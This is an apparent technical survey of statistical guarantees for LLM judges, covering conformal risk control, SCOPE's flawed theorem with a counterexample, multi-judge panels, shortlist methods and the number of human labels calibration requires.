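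**Label noise.** When Badshah and colleagues randomly flipped 5% of the calibration labels, the true error rate fell to about 5%, but coverage for Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench dropped from 24.8% to 5.9%. Flipped labels make correct verdicts look wrong, and these apparent errors use up about half of the 10% error limit. With 10% of labels flipped, even a perfect judge would appear to be wrong 10% of the time. Real annotators probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, which a judge with a good score tends to leave out anyway, so the loss of coverage may be smaller in practice.

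Thresholds calibrated on RewardBench, the easiest of the three benchmarks, gave error rates of 14.9% to 20.3% on the other two. Thresholds calibrated on those two gave error rates of only 3.5% to 6.7% on RewardBench, but with lower coverage. The theorem assumes that calibration and test cases are exchangeable, so neither result contradicts it.

### The step that fails

Theorem 2.1 in *SCOPE* makes a claim about a ratio of two averages:

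P(accepted and wrong) / P(accepted) ≤ α

Both probabilities are taken over the choice of calibration set and the new case. A calibration set on which the judge abstains completely adds nothing to either probability, so it drops out of their ratio, but it counts as a zero in the FDR.

The proof defines the new case's loss in the same way as the calibration losses: −α if the verdict is accepted and right, 1 − α if it is accepted and wrong, and 0 for an abstention. The theorem holds if the new case's expected loss at the chosen threshold λ̂ is at most zero. The proof relies on the claim that, because the cases are exchangeable, this expected loss equals the average loss of all n + 1 cases at λ̂. The n calibration losses add up to at most −1, and the new one is below 1, so the average is negative.

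But λ̂ depends only on the n calibration cases, and the rule picked it because those cases had a low total loss there. There is no reason to expect the new case's loss to be equally low. For example, if a wrong verdict on the new case trades places with a right calibration verdict above the threshold, the calibration set gains an error, and λ̂ may no longer pass.

*LEC* takes the same step in its proof, which *SCOPE* cites. Both papers refer to conformal risk control, but the proof for conformal risk control uses a threshold computed from all n + 1 cases and needs a monotone loss. *LEC* and *SCOPE* use the non-monotone loss that Angelopoulos analysed for the accepted error rate, with α subtracted from every entry.

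### A counterexample

A simple example shows that the theorem is false, not just that its proof is missing a step. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of cases, and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. The cases are independent, and the target is α = 10%. Whatever the threshold, 20% of accepted verdicts will be wrong, so the judge should abstain on every case.

SCOPE accepts a threshold as soon as the ten most confident calibration verdicts are all right, since ten times −0.1 is −1. This happens with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A calibration set that misses this chance can still pass further down the list, for example with one error among the top 20 or two among the top 30. In total, about 16% of large calibration sets produce a threshold. (This probability, q, solves q = (0.8 + 0.2q)¹⁰, because each error among the first ten verdicts has to be made up for later, with probability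 q each time.)

Each of these thresholds has a true error rate of 20% on the cases it accepts, so the ratio in the theorem is also 20%, twice the promised limit. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the ten most confident verdicts are all correct just as often in a set of 50,000 as in a set of 500. With 500 labels, such a threshold would usually accept only a few per cent of cases, which would limit the damage.

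The same example is a counterexample to the corresponding theorem in *LEC*. It satisfies every assumption of both theorems, since independent cases are always exchangeable and neither theorem requires an informative score.

### Why no rule can bound this ratio

A stricter rule, such as one requiring a sum of −5 instead of −1, would make bad thresholds rarer, but the ratio would still be 20%. Whatever the rule, the probability of accepting a wrong verdict from this judge is 0.2 times the probability of accepting any verdict, so the ratio is 20% unless the rule never accepts anything.

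A rule can't avoid this problem by accepting verdicts only from judges that look good in calibration, because a bad judge can look good by luck. Suppose a rule accepts verdicts only if all 500 calibration verdicts are right. The judge in the example passes this test with probability 0.8⁵⁰⁰, about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴⁹, but the ratio divides by that same probability, so it is still 20%.

The argument applies to any calibration set on which a rule accepts something. If the cases and scores stay the same but the human labels disagree with the judge at random 20% of the time, every pattern of right and wrong verdicts has some chance of occurring, including the one that led the rule to accept. A rule that satisfies the bound for every possible judge must therefore always abstain.

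Statisticians have long known about this difficulty. Gui and colleagues call the ratio the marginal FDR and note that Benjamini and Hochberg preferred the ordinary FDR in 1995 because the marginal FDR is impossible to control when every selection would be an error. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* makes the weaker claim that such criteria "can be difficult to control in finite sample in a model-free fashion". Without assumptions about the judge, the only way to control them is to abstain.

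Other guarantees are still possible because they account for how rarely a bad threshold is chosen. A high-probability guarantee with δ = 0.10 allows the judge in the example to receive a threshold in up to 10% of calibration sets. Fixed-sequence testing stays within this limit, but SCOPE's rule exceeds it at 16%. An FDR guarantee with the zero convention is also possible, since SCOPE's rule would give an FDR of about 16% × 20% = 3.2% in a large batch, well below 10%.

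### Why the measured error rates stayed within the target

The good results in *SCOPE* are not due to chance. The experiments averaged the error rates from each split, and this average differs from the ratio in the theorem. Wang and colleagues state that a split with no accepted answers counts as zero error. *SCOPE* appears to do the same, since it lists an error rate of 0.0% for settings with 0.0% coverage.

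For this kind of average, one can prove something close to what users want. The swap from the proof for Conformal Alignment also works for SCOPE's rule, as long as it exchanges one accepted error for another, because the numbers of accepted and wrong verdicts at λ̂ and below stay the same. The rule requires 1 + W ≤ αA, so 1/A is at most α/(1 + W). For independent cases, the same four steps then give

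E[ joint error rate at λ̂ / (A / (n + 1)) ] ≤ α

where the fraction counts as zero if the judge abstains on everything. The denominator is the coverage observed in the calibration set. If it were the true coverage, the fraction would be the accepted error rate itself.

The difference is small when the judge accepts many calibration verdicts. With 1,000 labels and 50% coverage, the observed coverage is typically between 48.5% and 51.5%, or within about 3% of the true value. An average accepted error rate of 10% could then be off by a few tenths of a percentage point. If the judge accepts only ten verdicts, the observed coverage could easily be off by a third, which makes the result much less informative.

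The main experiments are a favourable case. They used 1,000 calibration labels and scores that rank cases reasonably well, and the judges accepted between a quarter and nearly all of the verdicts. If almost every calibration set yields a threshold and coverage varies little, the average error rate nearly equals the ratio in the theorem. A team with a similar judge and similar data can therefore expect an average error rate of about 10%, although the theorem doesn't prove it.

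The published result closest to the counterexample comes from JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs on reasoning, mathematics and code. Qwen2.5-7B was right only 58.2% of the time, and its score ranked just 58.3% of right–wrong pairs of verdicts correctly, where guessing would give 50%. *SCOPE* reported an average error rate of 5.2%, below 10%, but average coverage was 2.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. Many splits may have had no accepted verdicts and counted as zero error. If half of them did, the other half had an average error rate of 10.4%. *SCOPE* doesn't report the total number of accepted errors across the 1,000 splits divided by the total number of accepted verdicts, which would estimate the ratio in the theorem.

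## Calibrating several thresholds, judges or candidates together, 2026

SCOPE and *Trust or Escalate* set one threshold for each judge. Three papers from August 2026 add something else to tune: a second threshold for verdicts that follow a web search, the relative thresholds of several judges, or the length of a shortlist of answers. All three report higher coverage, but they tune the extra quantity on the same labels that support the guarantee, and no paper's proof covers its whole procedure.

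### A second threshold after a web search

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) studies judges that decide whether an answer to a factual question is correct without seeing a reference answer. Such a judge may be uncertain only because it lacks a fact that a web search could supply.

Let c₁ be the judge's confidence when it relies on its own knowledge, and c₂ its confidence after reading the top three search results. Both come from the probabilities that the judge assigns to "True" and "False". The routing rule uses a threshold for each:

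1. If c₁ ≥ λ₁, accept the direct verdict.
2. Otherwise, search the web and judge again. If c₂ ≥ λ₂, accept the new verdict.
3. Otherwise, abstain.

The paper's lemma covers a pair of thresholds that the user fixes beforehand. Whether the rule accepts a verdict, and whether that verdict is right, then depends only on the case being judged. The accepted cases are therefore independent draws from the population of cases that this pair accepts, and their verdicts all have the same probability of being wrong. So the exact binomial bound applies to direct and search-based verdicts pooled together.

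Suppose the team in the running example adds a second pass of this kind. The first pass accepts 150 direct verdicts at λ₁ = 0.90, with 8 errors, and the second accepts 100 of the other 350 pairs, with 7 errors. The combined 15 errors in 250 verdicts give a p-value of about 0.018 for a true error rate of 10%. If the team had fixed both thresholds in advance, it could use them and raise its coverage from 30% to 50%.

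Badshah and colleagues search for the pair with the highest coverage among all those whose upper bound is at most α, rather than fixing a pair in advance. The candidates are the confidence values observed in the calibration set, so 1,000 labelled cases can give up to a million pairs. The selected pair depends on the labels and may have passed only because its error count happened to be low. The lemma doesn't cover such a pair. In the abstract, they write that the guarantee carries over to two thresholds "without additional assumptions", but in an appendix they acknowledge that certifying the selected pair requires accounting for the search.

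The appendix uses the Bonferroni correction for this. With δ = 0.05 and a million pairs, each test runs at a level of 5 × 10⁻⁸. For a target of 10%, a pair with no errors then needs 160 accepted verdicts to pass, instead of 29. The results below are averages over 100 random splits, with Qwen3-8B both answering the questions and judging the answers.

| Benchmark and target error | Coverage, uncorrected | Accepted error rate, uncorrected | Coverage, corrected |
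|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 15% | 91% | 14% | 64% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | 100% | 16% | 93% |
| Natural Questions, 15% | 24% | 13% | 0% |
| Natural Questions, 20% | 82% | 18% | 5% |
| PopQA, 15% | 100% | 12% | 93% |
| PopQA, 20% | 100% | 12% | 100% |
| HotpotQA, 15% | 49% | 13% | 0% |
| HotpotQA, 20% | 74% | 18% | 30% |

At a target error rate of 10%, the correction reduces coverage from 87% to 0% on PopQA and from 63% to 1% on TriviaQA. Badshah and colleagues state only that the corrected version's error rate stayed within the target.

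They keep the uncorrected version for their main experiments because its error rates were also within the target. But those rates are averages, and the guarantee limits the share of calibration sets that lead to an error rate above the target. The reported error rates vary between splits by one to two percentage points. With an average of 18% and a target of 20%, a standard deviation of one point would put about 2% of splits above the target, and two points would put about 16% above it. The guarantee allows at most 5%, so the published figures don't show whether the uncorrected version meets it.

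Still, the search probably did little harm here. On Natural Questions with a target of 20%, a pair that accepts 820 calibration verdicts passes only if its observed error rate is about 17.6% or lower. The error rate on new cases averaged 18%, so luck in the search accounts for less than a percentage point. Neighbouring pairs accept nearly the same cases, which leaves less room for luck than a million separate tests would. A user with 100 labels couldn't count on the search doing so little harm.

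Other methods give a valid guarantee with less loss of coverage than the correction. Fixed-sequence testing also works for pairs of thresholds, as long as the user sets the order beforehand, for example by lowering both thresholds together in small steps. Alternatively, the user can choose a pair on half of the labels and test it once on the other half, so the lemma applies. Going from 1,000 to 500 labels lowered the uncorrected coverage on HotpotQA only from 74% to 70% at a target of 20%. The user would have to choose a slightly more cautious pair than that, because it has to pass again on fresh cases, but the loss should be much smaller than the drop to 30% from the correction.

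**What the search contributes.** On HotpotQA at the 20% target, coverage was 5% with direct verdicts and 74% with search. About three quarters of that gain came from the change of prompt, since a variant that used the second prompt with an empty space where the search results would go reached 57%. Badshah and colleagues credit the retrieved evidence for the increase and write that the variants without retrieval reached at most 7%, which is inconsistent with the 57% in their own table. On TriviaQA, the variant with the empty space covered 83%, compared with 59% for direct verdicts and 100% with real search results.

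The guarantee is described for human labels, but the experiments use none. In the main results, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, labelled each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with reference answers, so the judge's "errors" are disagreements with that model. The labelling rule matters a great deal. With Qwen3-14B as the judge on Natural Questions and a target of 15%, coverage was 56% with these labels and 0% with labels from exact string matching, which marks a right answer as wrong if its wording differs.

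### Several judges on one panel

Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*, combine several judges that compare two replies in a conversation. Each judge's score is the probability it assigns to reply A, minus 0.5. The sign of the score gives the verdict and its size gives the confidence. They propose two simple ways to combine the judges:

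- **Score averaging** takes the mean of the judges' scores and treats it as the score of a single judge.
- **Decision voting** applies one shared threshold to every judge. A judge votes if its confidence is above the threshold and abstains otherwise. The panel gives a verdict only if more than half of all its judges vote for the same reply, so a panel of three needs two matching votes.

Both set the threshold with conformal risk control, so they limit only the joint error rate and need a monotone loss. Voting satisfies the monotonicity condition because raising the threshold can only remove votes. If reply A has two votes out of three, reply B has at most one and can't gain another, so the panel's verdict can change to an abstention but not to the opposite verdict.

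A shared threshold works well when the panel consists of one model run with different prompts and random seeds, but different models use different ranges of scores. Cheng and colleagues give the example of one judge that needs a threshold of about 0.05 and another that needs about 0.20. With a shared threshold of 0.20, the first judge would hardly ever vote.

Their third method, Marginal-Calibrated Conformal Consensus (MC³), gives each judge its own threshold in two phases:

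1. For each judge alone, find the lowest threshold at which its joint error rate in the calibration set is at most α. In the example, this might give 0.05 and 0.20.
2. Multiply all the thresholds by a common factor t, and use conformal risk control to find the lowest t at which the panel meets the target. With t = 1.2, the thresholds become 0.06 and 0.24.

The ratios between the thresholds stay as phase 1 set them, and phase 2 has only one number to choose.

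### The dialogue benchmark and its error rates

To test these methods, Cheng and colleagues took 100 conversations from each of three collections: ESConv (emotional support), MSC (long-running social chat) and DREAM (short dialogues from English exams). Four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each wrote a reply to every conversation, giving six pairs of replies per conversation and 1,800 in total. Three members of the research team labelled every pair and settled disagreements by discussion. The analysis leaves out ties. The judges came from the same four models.

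With a target of α = 0.10, nearly all the reported joint error rates are at or below 10%. Dividing them by coverage gives the accepted error rates, which the paper doesn't report. Each cell below lists the coverage, joint error rate and accepted error rate, in that order.

| Method | ESConv | MSC | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 81.5%, 9.4%, 11.5% | 34.6%, 10.3%, 29.8% | 46.3%, 9.3%, 20.1% |
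| One model run three times, averaging | 95.1%, 9.4%, 9.9% | 48.9%, 8.8%, 18.0% | 55.0%, 8.5%, 15.5% |
| One model run three times, voting | 97.3%, 9.8%, 10.1% | 49.5%, 9.7%, 19.6% | 56.6%, 8.2%, 14.5% |
| Three models, averaging | 84.5%, 9.2%, 10.9% | 39.6%, 8.6%, 21.7% | 50.8%, 8.9%, 17.5% |
| Three models, voting | 84.6%, 9.0%, 10.6% | 36.4%, 8.3%, 22.8% | 44.9%, 8.9%, 19.8% |

On MSC, nearly 30% of the single judge's accepted verdicts disagree with the human label. The judge would be wrong on 34.6% of pairs if it never abstained, so abstaining on two thirds of them lowers its error rate by only about 5 percentage points. Running the same model three times increases coverage and reduces errors among the accepted verdicts. Of the three methods for panels of different models, MC³ had the highest coverage on all three collections. On MSC, it accepted 46.2% of pairs with a joint error rate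 within 10%, so up to 21.6% of its accepted verdicts could be wrong.

Cheng and colleagues deliberately do not penalize abstention, because they have in mind settings where a human labels the remaining pairs. They describe the target as "directly interpretable as an exact error rate", but this is true only of the combined human and AI labels in such settings.

The six pairs from one conversation are not independent either. The experiments rightly keep each conversation within one half of the data, but the formula counts every pair as a separate case. The exchangeable units are the conversations, about 50 in each calibration set. If the formula used the average loss per conversation, the correction for the unknown case would be 1/51 instead of about 1/301, and the observed joint error rate could be at most 8.2% instead of 9.7%.

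### Do fitted ratios break exchangeability?

Conformal risk control requires the calibration cases and the new case to be interchangeable. Cheng and colleagues argue that MC³ satisfies this because the panel applies the same rule to every case once the ratios are fixed. But phase 1 computed the ratios from the calibration labels and not from the new case, so swapping the new case with a calibration case can change the ratios and therefore the rule.

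This is more than a missing step, because the theorem is false as stated. Take 20 labelled pairs in random order, use the first 19 for calibration and treat the last as the new case, with α = 0.10. Three judges make these mistakes and no others:

- On pair P, judges 1 and 2 are wrong with a confidence score of 0.40.
- On pair Q, judges 2 and 3 are wrong with a score of 0.40.
- On pair R, judges 1 and 3 are wrong with a score of 0.40.
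- Each judge is also wrong once on its own, on some other pair, with a score of 0.10.

Suppose P is the new case. Among the other 19 pairs, judges 1 and 2 each have one error at 0.40 and one at 0.10. The 10% limit allows only one error in 19, so phase 1 sets both their thresholds to 0.10. Judge 3 has two errors at 0.40, so its threshold is 0.40. With these thresholds, the panel makes no errors on the calibration set. Any lower t would let judge 3 vote on Q and R, and the panel would then make two errors where the formula allows only one. So t = 1, and on pair P judges 1 and 2 both vote for the wrong reply, which the panel therefore chooses.

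By symmetry, the same happens if Q or R is the new case. The panel therefore accepts a wrong verdict with probability 3/20, or 15%, instead of the promised 10%.

With three judges, the average joint error rate is at most about 1.5α if no scores are tied. This follows from counting wrong votes over all n + 1 cases, since Phase 1 allows each judge wrong votes on about a share α of them and an accepted error takes two. Only a very awkward arrangement of errors would reach this limit, and the joint error rates reported for MC³ are within 10%.

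The original proof holds if the user fits the ratios on one set of labelled cases and chooses t on another, because the ratios then do not depend on the second set or the new case. Splitting the labels lowers coverage only slightly, since the correction in phase 2 is still just half a percentage point with 200 labels. The user could also set the ratios without labels, for instance by giving each judge a threshold that half of its scores exceed on a pool of unlabelled pairs.

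The proof also assumes that every threshold from phase 1 is above zero. A judge whose error rate is within α when it never abstains gets a threshold of zero. Multiplying that threshold by t leaves it at zero, so the judge always votes. This could easily happen with a stronger judge or a looser target.

The experiments raise a further doubt about how the panel votes. Cheng and colleagues compare MC³ with a version that uses the thresholds from phase 1 directly. That version is invalid and exceeded the target on all three collections. On MSC, it accepted 67.0% of pairs. If each acceptance takes two votes, the three judges must have voted on at least 44.7% of pairs on average. But the most accurate judge, calibrated alone to the same target, voted on only 34.6%. The code may have counted a majority only among the judges that voted. Under that rule, a higher threshold can make the one judge that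 disagrees abstain, which can turn the panel's abstention into a wrong verdict, so the loss would no longer be monotone.

Once the ratios are fixed, though, a panel can be treated as a single judge whose confidence on a case is the highest t at which it would still give a verdict. Fixed-sequence testing can use this score to limit the accepted error rate directly, with a high-probability guarantee, which neither phase of MC³ offers. *From Debate to Decision*, by Wang, Xie and colleagues, likewise starts from the idea that when a group of language models debates a question, the whole pipeline should be calibrated rather than its individual members.

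Choosing the panel's judges also uses labels. Cheng and colleagues ranked their four judges by agreement with the human labels and kept the top three. This probably matters little with only four judges, but with dozens of candidates the selection would need its own labels. Discarding the weaker judges can also worsen results when the aim is calibrated probabilities, as Li (2026) found in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* by comparing the most accurate judges with the full panel on four benchmarks.

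### Choosing one answer out of many

Developers often generate ten answers and want the best one. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee of human agreement from two candidate answers to many by first reducing them to a shortlist.

**Localize.** The judge ranks all the candidates in each calibration case, and the user notes the rank of the answer that people preferred. The shortlist length, k, is the smallest number such that enough of these ranks are k or lower. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.10, k is the 90th smallest rank, so three candidates are enough if the judge's top three include the preferred answer in 90 cases. For a new case, the shortlist contains the preferred answer with probability at least 1 − α, averaged over calibration sets.

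In the **Decide** step, the judge picks one answer from the shortlist. Its confidence is the margin between the scores of the best and second-best candidates. The user sets a threshold for this margin by fixed-sequence testing, using only the calibration cases whose preferred answer made the shortlist. With probability at least 1 − δ, the pick is then wrong in at most a share ε of the accepted cases whose preferred answer is on the shortlist.

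Li and colleagues multiply the two results to get an agreement rate of at least (1 − ε)(1 − α) among accepted cases, or 81% if ε and α are both 0.10. However, what they prove is not enough to establish this combined guarantee.

The shortlist misses the preferred answer in at most 10% of all cases, but the user needs to know the miss rate among accepted cases. At 50% coverage, all the misses could fall among the accepted cases and make up 20% of them, which would lower the guaranteed agreement to 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. Li and colleagues rule this out by assuming that misses become rarer as the margin grows. They acknowledge that this is an assumption, though their measurements support it for the judges and datasets they checked.

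The combined claim also mixes two kinds of guarantee. The shortlist result holds on average over calibration sets, while the 81% agreement claimed in the corollary is supposed to hold for at least 90% of them. An unlucky calibration set can produce a shortlist that is too short, and δ doesn't account for this. The shortlist length k also comes from the same labels as the threshold. The effect is probably small, because k is a whole number that hardly changes from one large calibration set to the next.

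The user can avoid all three problems by fixing k on separate labels and using the shortlist only to compute a confidence score. The user then counts every wrong pick as an error, even when the preferred answer was not on the shortlist, and runs fixed-sequence testing with a target error rate of 19%. This guarantees 81% agreement with probability 1 − δ, without assuming anything about where the misses fall.

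### The results for ten candidates

Li and colleagues compare their method with the single-step rule from *Trust or Escalate*, applied to all ten candidates at once. For each dataset, they randomly split about 3,000 cases 1,000 times, using half the cases for calibration each time. The table shows the results for GPT-OSS-120B, the largest judge, with a target agreement of 81%, δ = 0.10 and the same type of margin score for both methods.

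| Dataset | Agreement without abstaining | One step: coverage, runs that met the target | Two steps: coverage, runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 58% | 56%, 76.4% | 70%, 96.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 54% | 50%, 71.7% | 64%, 95.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 60% | 58%, 79.3% | 72%, 97.1% |
| AlpacaEval | 57% | 55%, 74.8% | 69%, 96.3% |

With Qwen2.5-72B on TL;DR, the single-step rule's success rate fell from 82% with five candidates to 50% with twenty, while the two-step rule's stayed above 90%. A cascade of three judges raised the two-step rule's coverage on TL;DR to 81%.

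Li and colleagues blame the failures of the single-step rule on non-monotone confidence scores, as Jin and colleagues did for two candidates. Such scores can lower coverage but can't invalidate the guarantee, so a success rate of 50% points to a problem in the experiment.

The numbers are also inconsistent with each other. For Llama-3-8B on Chatbot Arena, the single-step rule with the simplest score had an average agreement of 74%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, and reportedly exceeded 81% in 47.6% of runs. With that average and standard deviation, agreement can exceed 81% in at most about 13% of runs, whatever the shape of the distribution.

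The two-step results have a similar problem. On TL;DR, Llama-3-8B agreed with the human label in 36% of cases when it always answered. With the margin between average probabilities as its score, the two-step rule accepted 39% of cases with 84% agreement, which accounts for about 33 of those 36 percentage points. The other 61% of cases would have an agreement rate of about 5%, lower than the 10% expected from picking one of ten answers at random. This score picks the same answer with or without a shortlist, so a better choice of answers can't explain the low rate. The gains in coverage need an independent check before anyone relies on them.

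Li and colleagues took their labels from datasets of pairwise comparisons, treating the answer people had preferred most often as the correct one. When a question had too few answers, they added new ones written by other language models. They tried to keep these worse than the preferred answer by having them imitate the style of a rejected one, but no person compared the new answers with the preferred one. A judge that picks a new answer is therefore marked wrong even if that answer is better. A guarantee about the best of ten answers would require people to compare all ten, which nobody did here.

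### Numerical ratings and current judges

Judges also often rate a single answer, for instance from 1 to 5, but none of the three papers offers a guarantee for such ratings. Li and colleagues list rating scales among the tasks that may need changes to the scoring and calibration.

The existing theory partly covers ratings. If the user counts a rating as wrong when it differs from the human rating by more than one point, every verdict is again right or wrong, and the binomial bound and fixed-sequence testing apply unchanged. But the user has to choose the cut-off, and with this one, a judge that always rates one point too high would have an error rate of zero.

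A user who cares about the size of the gap can limit its average instead. On a scale from 1 to 5, the largest possible gap is four points, so dividing by four gives a loss between 0 and 1, which the general version of *Learn then Test* accepts. Suppose a judge's ratings differ from the human ones by 0.5 points on average over 240 accepted cases, at a threshold the user fixed beforehand. At δ = 0.10, Langford's simple bound, which also holds for averages of such losses, adds 0.069 to the observed loss, or 0.28 points on the original scale. The user could then claim with 90% confidence that the average gap among accepted ratings is at most 0.78 points. The p-value in *Learn then Test* would usually give a somewhat tighter bound.

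The three papers also leave open how well the methods work with frontier models from 2026, which would probably agree with people more often and abstain less than the judges they tested. Badshah and colleagues used judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters, Cheng and colleagues stayed at 12 billion or below, and the strongest judge in *Localize-Then-Decide* is GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from 2025. All three sets of experiments also rely on token probabilities, so they don't cover commercial models for which these are unavailable.

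## How many human labels the guarantees need

A simple formula gives the minimum number of human labels a team needs for its calibration set. Most teams will need far more, because the number depends mainly on how close the judge's true error rate is to the target.

### The minimum for a high-probability guarantee

The strongest evidence a calibration set can offer is a run of accepted verdicts without a single error. If the true accepted error rate were α, n accepted verdicts would all be right with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. This is the p-value of the exact binomial test, so the threshold passes if

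(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − α), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

With fewer accepted verdicts than this, the threshold fails regardless of the labels. The table gives the minimum for several targets, and the smaller minimums for two methods whose guarantees hold only on average.

| Target error rate α | δ = 0.10 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 | Conformal risk control | SCOPE |
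|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 14 | 21 | 4 | 5 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 | 9 | 10 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 | 19 | 20 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 | 99 | 100 |

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns that 100% agreement on 30 samples "raises more questions than it answers". With δ = 0.05 and 30 correct verdicts out of 30, the formula gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the true error rate, just low enough to certify a target of 10%.

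If every accepted verdict is correct, Angelopoulos and colleagues' rule needs 1/α − 1 calibration cases, including those on which the judge abstains, while SCOPE needs 1/α correct accepted verdicts.

These methods need fewer labels because they promise less: neither limits how often a team ends up with a bad threshold.

Badshah and colleagues tested SCOPE with calibration sets of 50 to 1,000 labels. For Llama-3.1-70B on MT-Bench, average coverage was 36.0% with 50 labels, 49.9% with 200 and 54.8% with 1,000. They conclude that 200 labels are enough for nearly full coverage, and the averages mostly support this. The average error rate was at most 10% at every size, but a single team's threshold could still have a higher error rate. Suppose a team has 50 labels and a threshold that accepts 25 of its judge's verdicts. SCOPE's rule allows one error among those 25, and a threshold with a true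 error rate of 15% would pass 9% of the time.

### The gap between the judge and the target

Few judges get through calibration without errors. The test then needs enough verdicts to distinguish the judge's true accepted error rate, p, from α.

The normal approximation, which treats the number of errors as following a bell curve, gives a rough answer. Among n accepted verdicts, the judge makes np errors on average, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). The test allows about nα − z₁√(nα(1 − α)) errors, where z₁ is 1.28 for δ = 0.10. If the team wants an 80% chance of passing, this limit has to be z₂ = 0.84 standard deviations above np. Solving for n gives

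n ≈ [(z₁√(α(1 − α)) + z₂√(p(1 − p))) / (α − p)]²

For α = δ = 0.10, this comes to about 130 accepted verdicts if the true error rate is 5%, 400 if it is 7%, and 3,900 if it is 9%. The gap α − p is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number needed.

The exact binomial chances of passing, for a single threshold and the same α and δ, are:

| Accepted verdicts | Errors allowed | True rate 5% | True rate 7% | True rate 9% |
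|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 28% | 13% | 5% |
| 100 | 5 | 62% | 29% | 10% |
| 200 | 14 | 92% | 57% | 20% |
| 400 | 31 | 99% | 76% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 87 | over 99% | 98% | 40% |
| 4,000 | 375 | over 99% | over 99% | 80% |

The approximation is slightly optimistic because errors come in whole numbers. For example, with 400 verdicts, 32 errors would give a p-value just over 0.10, so the test allows at most 31.

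The table also shows how often a threshold with an acceptable true error rate fails the test. In the running example, the judge accepts 150 verdicts at 0.90, and the test allows 9 errors. If the true error rate equals the observed 5.3%, the threshold passes in about 72% of calibration sets and fails in the rest. A threshold of 0.80 passes in about 37% if its true error rate equals the observed 7.9%.

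The team would need about 860 accepted verdicts at the 0.80 threshold to raise that to roughly 80%. If the true error rate at the 0.70 threshold is 10.9%, no number of labels will reliably certify it, because more data would only make it clearer that this threshold misses the target.

Lowering the true error rate from 9% to 7% cuts the number of accepted verdicts needed by a factor of ten, so improving the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed more than any statistical refinement.

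### From accepted verdicts to labelled pairs

All the counts for the exact test are of accepted verdicts. If people label a random sample of pairs, the number of pairs they need to label is the number of accepted verdicts divided by coverage. The 860 verdicts at 0.80, where coverage is 48%, require about 1,800 labelled pairs.

The number of accepted verdicts also varies by chance. At a threshold with 12% coverage, 184 labels yield the minimum of 22 accepted verdicts only about half the time. A 95% chance of reaching that minimum requires about 250 labels.

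A team can avoid much of this cost by running the judge before paying for any labels. Fixed-sequence testing doesn't use labels for pairs that score below the last threshold it tests. In the running example it stopped at 0.80, so only 240 of the 500 labels affected the result. The team could have run the judge on 500 unlabelled pairs and bought labels for the 60 that scored 0.95 or more. Once that threshold passed its test, the team would have bought labels for the next 90 pairs, and so on until the first failure. The tests, and hence the guarantee, would be the same as with all 500 labels.

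The team has to fix the number of pairs beforehand, though. If it collects more whenever a threshold narrowly fails, bad thresholds get a second chance to pass, so it has to divide δ between the two attempts.

The cost of 860 labels depends on who provides them. Jung and colleagues paid their annotators $15 an hour. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. At five minutes per pair, 860 labels would cost about $1,100 at $15 an hour and about $36,000 at $500 an hour.

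### What δ and additional judges cost

For small α, the minimum number of human labels is roughly ln(1/δ)/α. Halving α doubles this number, as does lowering δ from 0.10 to 0.01, so greater confidence requires few extra labels compared with a stricter target.

The difference is larger for a judge that makes errors. If the judge's true error rate is 5% and the team wants an 80% chance of passing, lowering δ from 0.10 to 0.01 raises the number of accepted verdicts needed from about 130 to 310. Lowering α from 10% to 7% instead raises it to about 650, and no number is enough for an α of 5%.

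Splitting δ among the judges of a cascade does not by itself require many more labels per judge, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. With α = δ = 0.10, each of ten judges would need 44 accepted verdicts to pass with no errors, twice as many as a single judge would need.

A cascade needs more labels mainly because every judge needs its own accepted verdicts, and later judges see only the pairs that earlier ones leave. Suppose each of three judges accepts a third of the pairs it receives, with a true error rate of 5%. The third judge then accepts only 15% of all pairs. For an 80% chance of passing at δ/3, it needs about 215 accepted verdicts, which requires about 1,450 labelled pairs. The first judge alone, tested at the full δ, would need about 390 labelled pairs, but it would cover only 33% of pairs, while the cascade covers 70%.

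### More annotators or more cases

A budget of 1,000 votes can cover 1,000 pairs with one vote each or 200 pairs with five votes each. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) simulates the same choice for regression with human labels. The better option for certifying a judge depends on where the errors come from.

If the errors are mostly mistakes by annotators, more votes per pair can be worth a great deal. SCOPE's experiments with Llama-3.1-70B on RewardBench give an idea of the trade-off at α = 0.10:

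| Calibration set | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 1,000 labels | 93.3% |
| 200 labels | 90.1% |
| 1,000 labels, 5% flipped at random | 64.6% |
| 1,000 labels, 10% flipped at random | 13.6% |

Losing four fifths of the labels reduced coverage by about 3 points, while flipping a tenth of them reduced it by about 80. If each vote had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of five votes would be wrong only 0.9% of the time, so it would be much better to collect five votes on each of 200 pairs than one vote on each of 1,000. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) similarly found in *Quantity vs Quality* that the noisier the training labels, the more it helped to relabel old examples instead of adding new ones.

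If people agree with each other and the judge is wrong on 5% of the accepted pairs, extra votes on each pair are wasted. The team needs about 130 accepted pairs whether it collects one vote or five on each, so five votes per pair would require 650 votes instead of 130.

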